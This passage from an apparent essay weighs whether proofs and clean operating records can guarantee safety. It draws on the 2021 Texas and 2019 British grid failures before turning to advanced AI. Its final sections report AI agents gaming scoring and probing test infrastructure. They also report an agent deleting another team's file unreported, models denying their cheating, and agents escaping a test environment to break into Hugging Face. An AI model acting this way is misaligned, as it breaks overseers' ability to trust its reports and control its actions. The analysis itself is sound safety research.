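| Generation unavailable | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW (average over 54 hours) |
| Surplus or shortfall | 1,352 MW surplus | about 28,000 MW shortfall |

The shortfall is a rough calculation from the figures above, which combine a peak with an average. At the worst point, operators had to disconnect 20,000 megawatts of customer demand.

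Outages were 2.4 times as large as in ERCOT's extreme scenario. That comparison is a little unfair to ERCOT, because the 34,000 megawatts of outages include frozen wind turbines, and ERCOT covered poor wind output in a separate scenario that removed 5,279 megawatts. Adding that to the outages in the extreme scenario gives 19,232 megawatts, and actual outages were still 77 percent higher.

ERCOT never combined low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages. FERC and NERC did so afterwards and calculated a shortfall of 3,927 megawatts. A conservative model would have included this combination automatically, because an interval calculation takes the worst value of every quantity at once. It would have shown before the winter that nobody could guarantee enough power. Instead, NERC (2020) reported in its winter assessment that ERCOT anticipated no reliability issues. Yet even the 1,352-megawatt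 surplus was below the 2,300 megawatts of reserves at which ERCOT declares an emergency.

This supports the defence, although the warning would have been about a much smaller shortage than the one that occurred. If ERCOT had responded by adding 3,927 megawatts of reliable capacity, the calculation would no longer have shown a shortfall, but Texas would still have been short by at least 16,000 megawatts in February.

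### Could anyone have justified a wider bound?

ERCOT's figures were percentiles rather than bounds. The 13,953 megawatts were the 95th percentile of expected outages, so ERCOT itself expected worse outages one time in 20. The low-wind figure was the fifth percentile of output in the 100 tightest hours, counted either for each of five recent winters or across all five. None of those winters included February 2011, when cold stopped plants in Texas and the Southwest and forced operators to disconnect customers.

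A longer record would have helped, but not enough. FERC and NERC put the unplanned outages that built up during the 2011 event at 14,702 megawatts. A planner who doubled that figure and assigned all of it to Texas would have allowed for about 29,400 megawatts, still less than the actual outages.

A bound based on the owners' stated design limits would also have been wrong, even if a planner had assumed that every plant stops once the temperature falls below its limit. Across the whole region hit by the storm, 81 percent of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the plant's stated limit. Many owners did not know their plants' limits, and 26 generating units in Texas had no plan for winter.

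To justify a better model, someone would have had to establish how the plants behaved in cold, wind and ice. ERCOT and the regional reliability body had visited 75 to 80 generating units a year since 2011. Their inspectors could see whether staff were carrying out a unit's winter plan, but found it hard to judge whether the plan was any good unless the unit had already frozen in an earlier winter.

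Building enough extra plants to get Texas through the February 2021 storm would have been expensive. About 41 percent of expected capacity was unavailable. If new plants had failed at the same rate, the state would have needed about 48,000 megawatts more than it had, an increase of 58 percent. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses from the outages at $80 billion to $130 billion. If such a storm comes once in 30 years, the losses average $2.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year, or $55 to $90 a year for each extra kilowatt. On economic grounds alone, the plants would have been worth having only if they cost less than that to build and maintain. This comparison leaves out the deaths of at least 210 people, most of them connected with the loss of power.

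Protecting existing plants and gas wells from the cold was probably a much better investment, because it reduces outages instead of adding capacity that might also freeze. The Dallas analysts concluded that the losses justified it. A planner in 2020 therefore had good reason to distrust the 13,953-megawatt figure and to pay for winter protection, but would have struggled to defend 34,000 megawatts as the right figure.

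Even after the February 2021 storm, ERCOT was slow to widen its scenarios. According to S&P Global (2021), the highest demand it considered for the following winter was 72,772 megawatts, about 4,000 below the estimate for February 2021. By late 2022 its seasonal assessment did cover a repeat of the storm, and KERA News' *Extreme winter weather could still lead to blackouts* (2022) reported that blackouts would again be likely in that case. A conservative model should produce that result when the system isn't safe, but Texas had to run its grid that winter anyway. Under guaranteed safe AI, an action that fails verification would not go ahead, so a pessimistic bound is more useful there, at least where people can do without the action.

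### Eighty seconds in Britain

On 9 August 2019, the British grid lost far more generation than its operator, National Grid ESO, had prepared for, and automatic load shedding stopped the resulting decline in frequency. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) describes the sequence of events.

The British grid's frequency should stay near 50 hertz. National Grid ESO was holding enough fast reserve to replace 1,000 megawatts, the largest single loss it expected. At 4:52 p.m. lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line returned to normal about 20 seconds later.

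| Event | Megawatts lost | Running total | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generators on local networks disconnect, as expected after lightning | 150 | 150 | |
| The Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 | 887 | |
| A steam turbine trips at the Little Barford gas plant | 244 | 1,131 | Falls rapidly |
| More small generators disconnect because the frequency is changing so fast | 350 | 1,481 | Reaches 49.1 Hz, then recovers to 49.2 |
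| A gas turbine trips at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 | Falls to 48.8 Hz |
| Relays disconnect about 1,000 megawatts of demand | | | Begins to recover |
| A second gas turbine trips at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 | |

UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* reports that 1.1 million customers lost power less than 80 seconds after the lightning strike. Control-room staff brought in more generation, and the frequency was back at 50 hertz by 4:57. Customers were without power for 15 to 45 minutes, and local network companies had reconnected all of them by 5:37. The automatic disconnection scheme had not operated for more than a decade.

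The bound failed, since the grid had lost 1,691 megawatts before load shedding began. The British standard raises the reserve requirement to 1,260 megawatts when the Sizewell nuclear plant is running at full power, but even that would have been too little. National Grid ESO described the event as extremely rare and unexpected. That description fits if the losses at Hornsea and Little Barford were separate accidents, but both began immediately after the same lightning strike. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019* asked soon after the event whether they were independent. If the lightning set off both, a conservative model should have counted everything that one strike could disconnect.

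The fallback did work. UKERC suggests that load shedding could be credited with saving the system from complete collapse. It disconnected only 973 megawatts of demand for at most 45 minutes, or about 730 megawatt-hours. North America's supply emergencies in 2021, the worst of them in Texas, left about 1,400 times as much demand unserved. Holding nearly twice as much reserve at all hours might not be worth the cost if it prevents only one short power cut a decade. National Grid ESO recommended a review of the standard to weigh the cost of more reserve against the benefit.

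Britain's automatic fallback is the best evidence here for the defence of model-based guarantees. It worked because its relays measured frequency, which falls when power is short, whatever the cause. The designers therefore did not have to foresee the lightning, the wind farm's response or the faulty valve that stopped the first gas turbine. A monitor like this can catch failures that nobody has imagined, provided that they affect the quantity it measures.

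### Fallbacks depend on models too

Britain's load-shedding scheme was supposed to remove about 5 percent of demand, or some 1,450 megawatts on that day's forecast. The relays cut off 973 megawatts, but about 600 megawatts of small generators also disconnected, according to the UK government's *GB Power System* (2019). Some of these generators may have been on the same circuits as the customers. Net relief was only about 350 megawatts, and the loss of the second gas turbine then offset 187 megawatts of that. The scheme relied on a model in which a local circuit only consumes power, which was becoming less accurate as people connected solar panels and other generators to local networks.

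Automatic protection may have kept equipment safe on 9 August, but it also worsened the power shortage and interrupted services. Some of the small generators had their own monitors, relays that shut a generator down when a rapid change in frequency suggests it has lost its connection to the main grid. That day the frequency was changing rapidly for another reason, and the relays disconnected 350 megawatts of generation that the grid needed. About 60 trains also shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and half of them could not restart until a technician arrived. Ipswich hospital lost power because of its own protection equipment.

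The British scheme responds to falling frequency, so it would probably have done no better than the Spanish and Portuguese defence plans in 2025, when the danger was rising voltage.

In Texas, load shedding saved the grid but also reduced its fuel supply. Early on 15 February, the frequency fell so low that relays would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of generation if it had stayed there for nine minutes. That could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Operators raised the frequency after a little over four minutes by ordering companies to disconnect customers. But those companies had not marked most gas wells and processing plants as critical, so some of these facilities lost power too, and less gas reached the power plants. FERC and NERC could not establish how much of the gas loss was due to the power cuts, because the cold was also stopping wells.

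The manual and automatic fallbacks also competed for the same circuits. Texas companies had to keep at least a quarter of demand available for automatic load shedding, and they also tried to spare hospitals and other critical users. This left too few circuits to rotate the outages, and some people had no power for as long as four days in freezing weather. Operators kept the grid safe, but some customers died as a result of the outages. Companies also ended up disconnecting some of the circuits they had reserved, which left less demand for the automatic scheme to shed if the frequency fell again.

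A monitor must also interpret what it detects. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a self-driving car must detect when visibility or road conditions move outside the limits assumed in its safety case, and determine how this affects safe operation. The British generators' relays detected a real change in frequency but misinterpreted it.

### What the backup has to achieve

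The three emergencies met the conditions for a successful defence to different degrees:

| | Did the bound include the event? | Did a monitor detect the danger in time? | Did the fallback reach a safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | No | Yes, with minutes to spare | For the grid, but not for many customers |
| Britain, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes, within about five minutes |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | No, because the studies assumed that plants would control voltage | No, because the plans relied mainly on frequency | No |

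The bound failed in all three, which is unsurprising, since an emergency that stays within the bound rarely attracts an investigation. These cases therefore can't show how often bounds fail. They do show how much then depends on the fallback:

P(catastrophe) = P(bound fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the bound has failed)

If the bound fails once a decade, then meeting a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years requires a fallback that fails at most once in 1,000 such emergencies. Engineers can test a backup thousands of times in ordinary conditions, but those tests don't measure how often it fails when the bound has already failed. The cold that broke ERCOT's bound also froze the gas wells, and load shedding could only worsen the voltage rise that spread through Spain. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, which is the mistake planners made about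 power plants.

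## How much can a record without catastrophe prove?

Decades of operation without a catastrophe are evidence that a grid is safe, but for very rare events this evidence is much weaker than it seems. People who trust a grid often cite this record because nobody can directly measure how often a bound and its fallback fail together.

### Fifty clean years

Suppose a grid has run for 50 years without a collapse that took weeks to repair. Treat each year as an independent trial with the same probability p of such a collapse. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so we can ask how high p could be before the chance of a clean record fell to 5 percent:

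(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. It gives 3/n as the 95 percent upper limit on p, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

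After 50 years without a collapse, the upper limit on the collapse rate is 6 percent a year, so the record can't rule out a collapse about every 17 years. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 a year, the figure in Dalrymple's sample specification, would take 30,000 years without a collapse.

The limit is a poor estimate of the actual risk. A planner who used 6 percent as the expected risk would predict three collapses in a 50-year period that had none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits can backfire in later calculations and argue that it is better to be candid than conservative.

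Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula that is closer to a best guess. If an observer starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 50 clean years there are even odds of another 50, and about a 2 percent chance of a collapse in the next year.

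Both calculations assume that failures don't cluster in bad spells. Suppose instead that each decade is either calm, with no collapses, or bad, with one every year. A record of five calm decades is still consistent with up to 45 percent of decades being bad, so the long-run average could be as high as 0.45 collapses a year, nearly eight times the limit for independent years. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may depend on one another, a long run of successes will eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system unless that confidence was high enough at the start. One likely reason is that a system whose failures cluster would also be expected to have long clean runs.

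Pooling data from many grids gives a longer record. A hundred grids with 50 years each without catastrophe would lower the limit to 0.06 percent per grid per year, but only if the grids were alike and failed independently. A solar storm or a flaw in widely used software could hit many of them at once.

### One in a billion per hour

Aviation has a much stricter target than one in 10,000 a year. Rules for civil airliners commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that an aircraft meets the target takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously.

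In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years.

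Testers could also repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement, but the most common faults show up first, and the later ones can take too long to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

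Several teams can also write the same program and let the versions vote. This would greatly reduce the testing needed if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which the versions did not fail independently, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that acts only once a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Grid operators reassess their system every half hour, so a program that advised them might act rarely enough for the exception to help. But most of those fast tests would have to run on a simulated grid, so their results would depend on the model being right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly argue that cheap computing allows far more simulated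 tests but leaves doubts about whether the test set-up can be trusted.

These results are a reason not to treat a few decades of safe operation as proof of extreme safety. They also help explain the interest in guaranteed safe AI, because if testing can't establish a very low failure rate, the evidence has to come from another source.

### Adding a proof to the record

A clean record supports stronger conclusions when there was already good reason to expect one. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to explain how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft software. They start with the probability that a program contains no dangerous fault at all, which I'll write as f in the formula. If a faulty program fails with probability q each time it is used, the chance of surviving n uses is

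f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. Someone who is 99 percent sure that a program is fault-free can be at least 99 percent sure that it will never fail. A bound on the failure rate can't provide this assurance, because a program with any constant failure rate above zero will eventually fail.

A clean record then adds confidence about the remaining cases. If the program is faulty and q is high, it would probably have failed already. If q is very low, it will probably survive a while longer. An assessor can calculate the worst case, which lies between these, without knowing q. With 90 percent initial confidence that a system is fault-free, any period of clean operation gives at least 94 percent confidence that the system will run without failure for a further period five times as long. The observer who started with no view about the failure rate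 would put the chance of this at only 17 percent.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) applies this approach to self-driving cars, formalising the common practice of starting small and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Rushby and colleagues describe the same process for airliners. A new type might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to justify the tens of millions that a successful type will make. But those test flights may be enough to justify flying a small fleet for six months, and those six months then help to justify the next six.

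This reasoning is the best way for a supporter of model-based guarantees to use a clean record, but it depends on how confident they were before seeing the record. Hardly anyone could claim to be 90 percent sure that a continental grid has no weakness that could cause a collapse. The claim is more plausible for a small verified program, although its proof may still contain an error or rest on a false assumption.

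A method's past success doesn't quickly remove these doubts. If a method has produced n systems, all of them successful, and we had no prior view of its reliability, the chance that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and it takes 98 to reach 99 percent. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The later study by Fonseca and colleagues is a start, but it covered three research prototypes, which are too few to estimate a rate.

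### When the argument itself may be wrong

A proof that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose the proved risk is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model behind the proof is flawed, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The possibility of a flawed model adds a risk of one in 10,000, so the total is also about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the proved figure.

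| Proved risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (Ord and colleagues' example) | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely changes the total, but reducing the chance of a flaw, or the harm a flaw would do, lowers it almost in proportion.

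A complicated model probably has more than a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The 1975 forecast of nuclear core melts is another reason for caution, because it was too low by a factor of about five.

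"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof mainly guards against calculation errors. If each kind of error had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, removing all calculation errors would reduce the total chance of a flaw only from about 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Model errors can have large effects even when experts know that the stakes are high. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected reactions involving one form of lithium.

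Another of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Before it opened, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying planets or stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to study the question would be on a planet that had escaped them, and would see much the same clean record.

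The corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless in this case. But the same problem affects any record of avoiding human extinction, since nobody would be left to record a failure. People survive blackouts and can record them, so the grid's record is better evidence about blackouts than humanity's survival is about extinction.

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is mainly a reason to think the true risk is higher, because the estimate has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. If the estimate were 50 percent, the true risk could just as well be lower. Ord and colleagues argue that some risks can still be acceptable even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. For example, physicists had three successive arguments that the Large Hadron Collider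 would not produce dangerous black holes, and each still applied if the ones before it failed.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, recommends similar "backup claims" to regulators. He imagines that 90 percent of new airliner types have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million per flight, while the other 10 percent have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If engineers also have a separate argument that the risk is at most one in 10,000, and it holds for nine in ten of the types whose main claim is wrong, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 9,000. If the backup argument always held, the risk would fall 100-fold, to about one in 100,000.

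### How a clean record reduces the doubt

Safe operation also reduces the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, start with a claim that may be wrong and update it after each use without an accident. As before, the dangerous case is the one in between, where the claim is wrong but not so badly wrong that an accident should already have happened. If d is a small initial doubt and r is the number of clean trials, the doubt adds at most about

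d / (e · r), where e ≈ 2.718

to the risk in the next trial. In their example, an assessor is 80 percent sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the assessor can claim a limit of one in 10,000, which is still ten times the original claim.

Suppose that 50 years ago engineers were 99 percent sure of a proved bound for a grid, and that the grid has not collapsed since. By the formula, the remaining doubt would add at most about 0.007 percentage points, or one in 14,000, to next year's risk. Using the record alone, the rule of three could only limit the risk to 6 percent. So if the original confidence was justified, the record and the proof together support a stronger claim than either could alone.

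However, the doubt shrinks only after the grid has run safely. When the grid began operating, the doubt could have added as much as 1 percent to the risk, and the people who depended on the grid bore that risk while the record accumulated. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if a claim about an aircraft is wrong, but that approach doesn't work for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

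The record also has to contain enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log shows four errors but not their types, an assessor has to make an assumption about the types. Salako and Muhammad found that even assumptions meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A count of blackouts that omits near misses may mislead in a similar way.

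### Model errors that add up

Ord and colleagues' formula suits a flaw present in the model from the start. A model may instead be wrong only at certain moments, such as when a sensor sticks or customers behave unusually. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula covers this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof gives an assurance of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps in a year. If ε is one in 100,000,

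(1 − 0.00001)^105,120 ≈ e^(−1.05) ≈ 0.35

A perfect proof therefore gives only about 35 percent assurance for the year, compared with 84 percent in the earlier example, which had the same ε but half-hour steps. The assurance is lower because the same error rate per step means six times as many errors per year. If errors instead arose at a fixed rate per hour, shorter steps would have a smaller ε and the assurance would stay at 84 percent.

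The 35 percent is a lower bound because the formula counts every model error as a disaster. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini recommended the same cautious assumption for any system whose safety argument relies on assumptions that may fail. In practice, a model can be wrong about something that doesn't matter at the time, or a margin can absorb the error. If only a fraction h of errors cause harm, the assurance is about e^(−nεh):

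| Share of model errors that cause harm | Assurance over one year |
|---|---|
| All | 35% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |

Model errors are much easier to observe than catastrophes, which strengthens the case for model-based guarantees. By the rule of three, 300,000 steps without a mismatch would show with 95 percent confidence that ε, the chance of a mismatch at each step, is at most one in 100,000. At five minutes per step, that takes less than three years. Engineers can't demonstrate in that time that the yearly risk of catastrophe is as low as one in 10,000, but they can measure how often the model is wrong and try to show separately that most errors are harmless.

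The difficulty is h, the share of errors that could cause a catastrophe. If every error could cause one, demonstrating a yearly risk of one in 10,000 by counting errors would again take about 30,000 years. Engineers can reduce h with margins and fallbacks, but a value measured in ordinary conditions may be much too low for an emergency, as with tests of backups.

### Old evidence in new conditions

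All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the period on record. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without needing help from its test driver. They write that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that this inference may fail if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Even if conditions stay the same, the rule of three gives a higher upper limit of three failures per million miles.

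*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth after conditions change. In its example, an assessor wants to know whether a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter will be safe there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of the winter driving and 9 percent of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth only about 120 clean summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

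Grids have changed more than that. Solar plants have replaced generators that controlled voltage, and data centres disconnect in ways that older factories did not. If only the last ten of 50 clean years resemble present conditions and we count only those, the upper limit on the yearly risk rises from 6 to 26 percent. If we also count the other 40 years at the rate in the driving example, they add the equivalent of about five years, and the limit is 18 percent. The rate for grids could be quite different, but giving the old years even that much weight would require a reason to think that the new conditions are no worse.

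Each repair to a grid makes its earlier record less relevant, as it does for a reactor. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of operation can show that it hasn't.

Some of the evidence for the undermining reading also becomes weaker when conditions change. Utilities have corrected the model that failed in 1996, for example, so the western grid's break-up is now less useful for judging how likely the same failure is.

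## Does evidence from infrastructure carry over to advanced AI?

Grid engineers can still use most of what they learned before solar plants and data centres arrived, because the physics and much of the equipment are the same. An advanced AI system has far less in common with a grid. Critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI have argued since the 2024 paper about whether proofs can be useful for such systems, and their debate shows the most important differences.

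### The argument over proofs for AI

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs never cover the physical world, and gives the example of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson adds that a guarantee about the physical world requires detailed data on the starting conditions as well as a model, and that it is hard to confirm that a given machine is the one the proof describes. He thinks it much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates.

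In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, said that errors can arise between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the working program, and between the program and reality. He argued that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't cause harm. He also considers large neural networks far too big for formal tools to analyse.

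Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, objects that AI systems work in open worlds, where they meet things no designer listed. He argues that safety cannot be proved there, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment in which a network was trained on six classes of images and then shown images from four new classes. Some of the new images landed among the familiar ones in the network's internal representation, so a detector using that representation could not have noticed that they were new. Dietterich concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect everything new. This is a problem for runtime monitors too. Britain's load-shedding relays worked in 2019 because almost any shortage of power lowers the grid's frequency,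 but a camera's output has no single quantity that changes whenever something unfamiliar appears.

Nora Ammann agrees in her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that the guarantees are about a model, and she relies on conservative models and monitors to cover the difference between the model and reality. She agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about neural networks, but answers that the verifier would check what an AI system proposes to do, without analysing the system itself. She limits the method to domains like grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

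Her broadest argument is still that every approach needs assumptions, and the model-based approach makes people write them down. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), on securing AI agents, similarly treats the limits of a proof as the conditions that give it meaning. Writing assumptions down is an advantage, but the Spanish blackout suggests that it depends heavily on checking whether they hold. Red Eléctrica had stated its assumption that every generator obeyed the rules, but the assumption was false.

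The first comment under Ammann's post, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. He grants that these are often different advocates. He also doubts that anyone can build conservative models tight enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration. Another comment, evidently by Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, says the critics have the implication backwards. He argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to have flaws, which powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit, not that a proof makes security easy.

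### Surroundings that search for errors

Omohundro points to the most important difference between AI and a grid. Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for the weakest part of a planner's model. An AI system that optimises against a model can have the same effect without intending any harm.

Suppose that a world model is dangerously wrong about one in a million of the plans that a controller could choose. If plans came up at random, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of being a dangerous one. A system that compares ten million plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result will almost certainly have considered at least one of them:

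1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995 percent

A controller that searches extensively for the best plan will choose a dangerous one if an error in its model makes that plan look better than all the sound ones. Engineers can measure within a few years how often a model is wrong in ordinary operation, but that figure could greatly underestimate how often it is wrong about the plans such a controller chooses.

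*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a physical example. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram might show that no program can change a certain memory cell. But rapidly changing the cells on either side can disturb that cell electrically and change it. Ordinary programs would rarely cause such an error by accident. The page gives this example as a reason not to demand proofs, although the book is among the most pessimistic about AI.

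AI agents already exploit gaps in the tasks people give them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In early December 2026, the average rates across 25 scenarios were 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

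Even at the lowest rate, a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each task, an agent has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the tasks are independent. Everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and most cheating does little harm, so the 55 percent figure is not an estimate of danger.

Models cheat more on security tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried to stop the behaviour by giving 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, and his team audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure,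 reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more than before. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure. This differs from infrastructure hazards such as hurricanes, which do not change course when engineers strengthen a power line.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a security test escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the incident. This breakout fits the undermining reading's fifth premise well, because the system under test itself caused a state its testers had presumably not planned for.

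However, none of these agents had to get a proof past a verifier. They exploited incomplete instructions and weak scoring and containment. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests, because a program must be correct in every case, not only the tested ones. Proofs do address gaps in testing, but the specification can still have gaps. If the specification for the shared store had required only a certain amount of free space, the agent could have proved that deleting the other team's file met it. The cheating results are therefore stronger evidence about the difficulty of writing specifications than about world models.

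Proofs also have an advantage here that doesn't show up in grid statistics. A proof about every case in a family covers the cases an attacker would pick as well as those that arise by chance. The attackers' failure to break the proved isolation on DARPA's helicopter is better evidence about how systems hold up under attack than any number of years without a grid failure. But those tests assumed correct hardware, and disturbing a memory cell through its neighbours breaks that kind of assumption.

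### Recovery and repair

Engineers restarted the grid after every blackout described above. Restarting it could not undo the deaths in Texas in 2021, but investigators could still work out what had gone wrong and utilities could prepare for the next winter. Some failures of advanced AI might leave nobody able to investigate or prepare. Some of the systems Ammann has in mind might copy themselves out of their developer's control and spread like malware. Engineers cannot switch such a system off by opening a circuit breaker, because they may not know where the copies are.

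Repair after failure is also slower than it sounds when only large failures count. Suppose that a system starts with one catastrophe every ten years, and that each catastrophe prompts a repair that halves the rate. Ten catastrophes would bring the rate down to about one in 10,000 a year. The expected time needed would be

10 + 20 + 40 + … + 5,120 = 10,230 years

Grid engineers learn mostly from smaller failures and near misses, such as the data centres that disconnected in Virginia without causing a blackout. AI developers can do the same only if small failures come before large ones, and there is some reason to hope they will. AI agents cheat often, usually with little harm, and researchers can study each case. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If that holds generally, cheating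 is a useful early warning of worse failures.

Learning from experience is harder with AI than with a grid for two reasons. First, a repair may move the problem instead of removing it, as in Kouremetis's experiment. Second, AI systems change much faster, and a long record with one model is only partly relevant to its successor. Gray Swan lists reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, whereas the western grid's coordinating council asks for updated tests of a power plant every five years.

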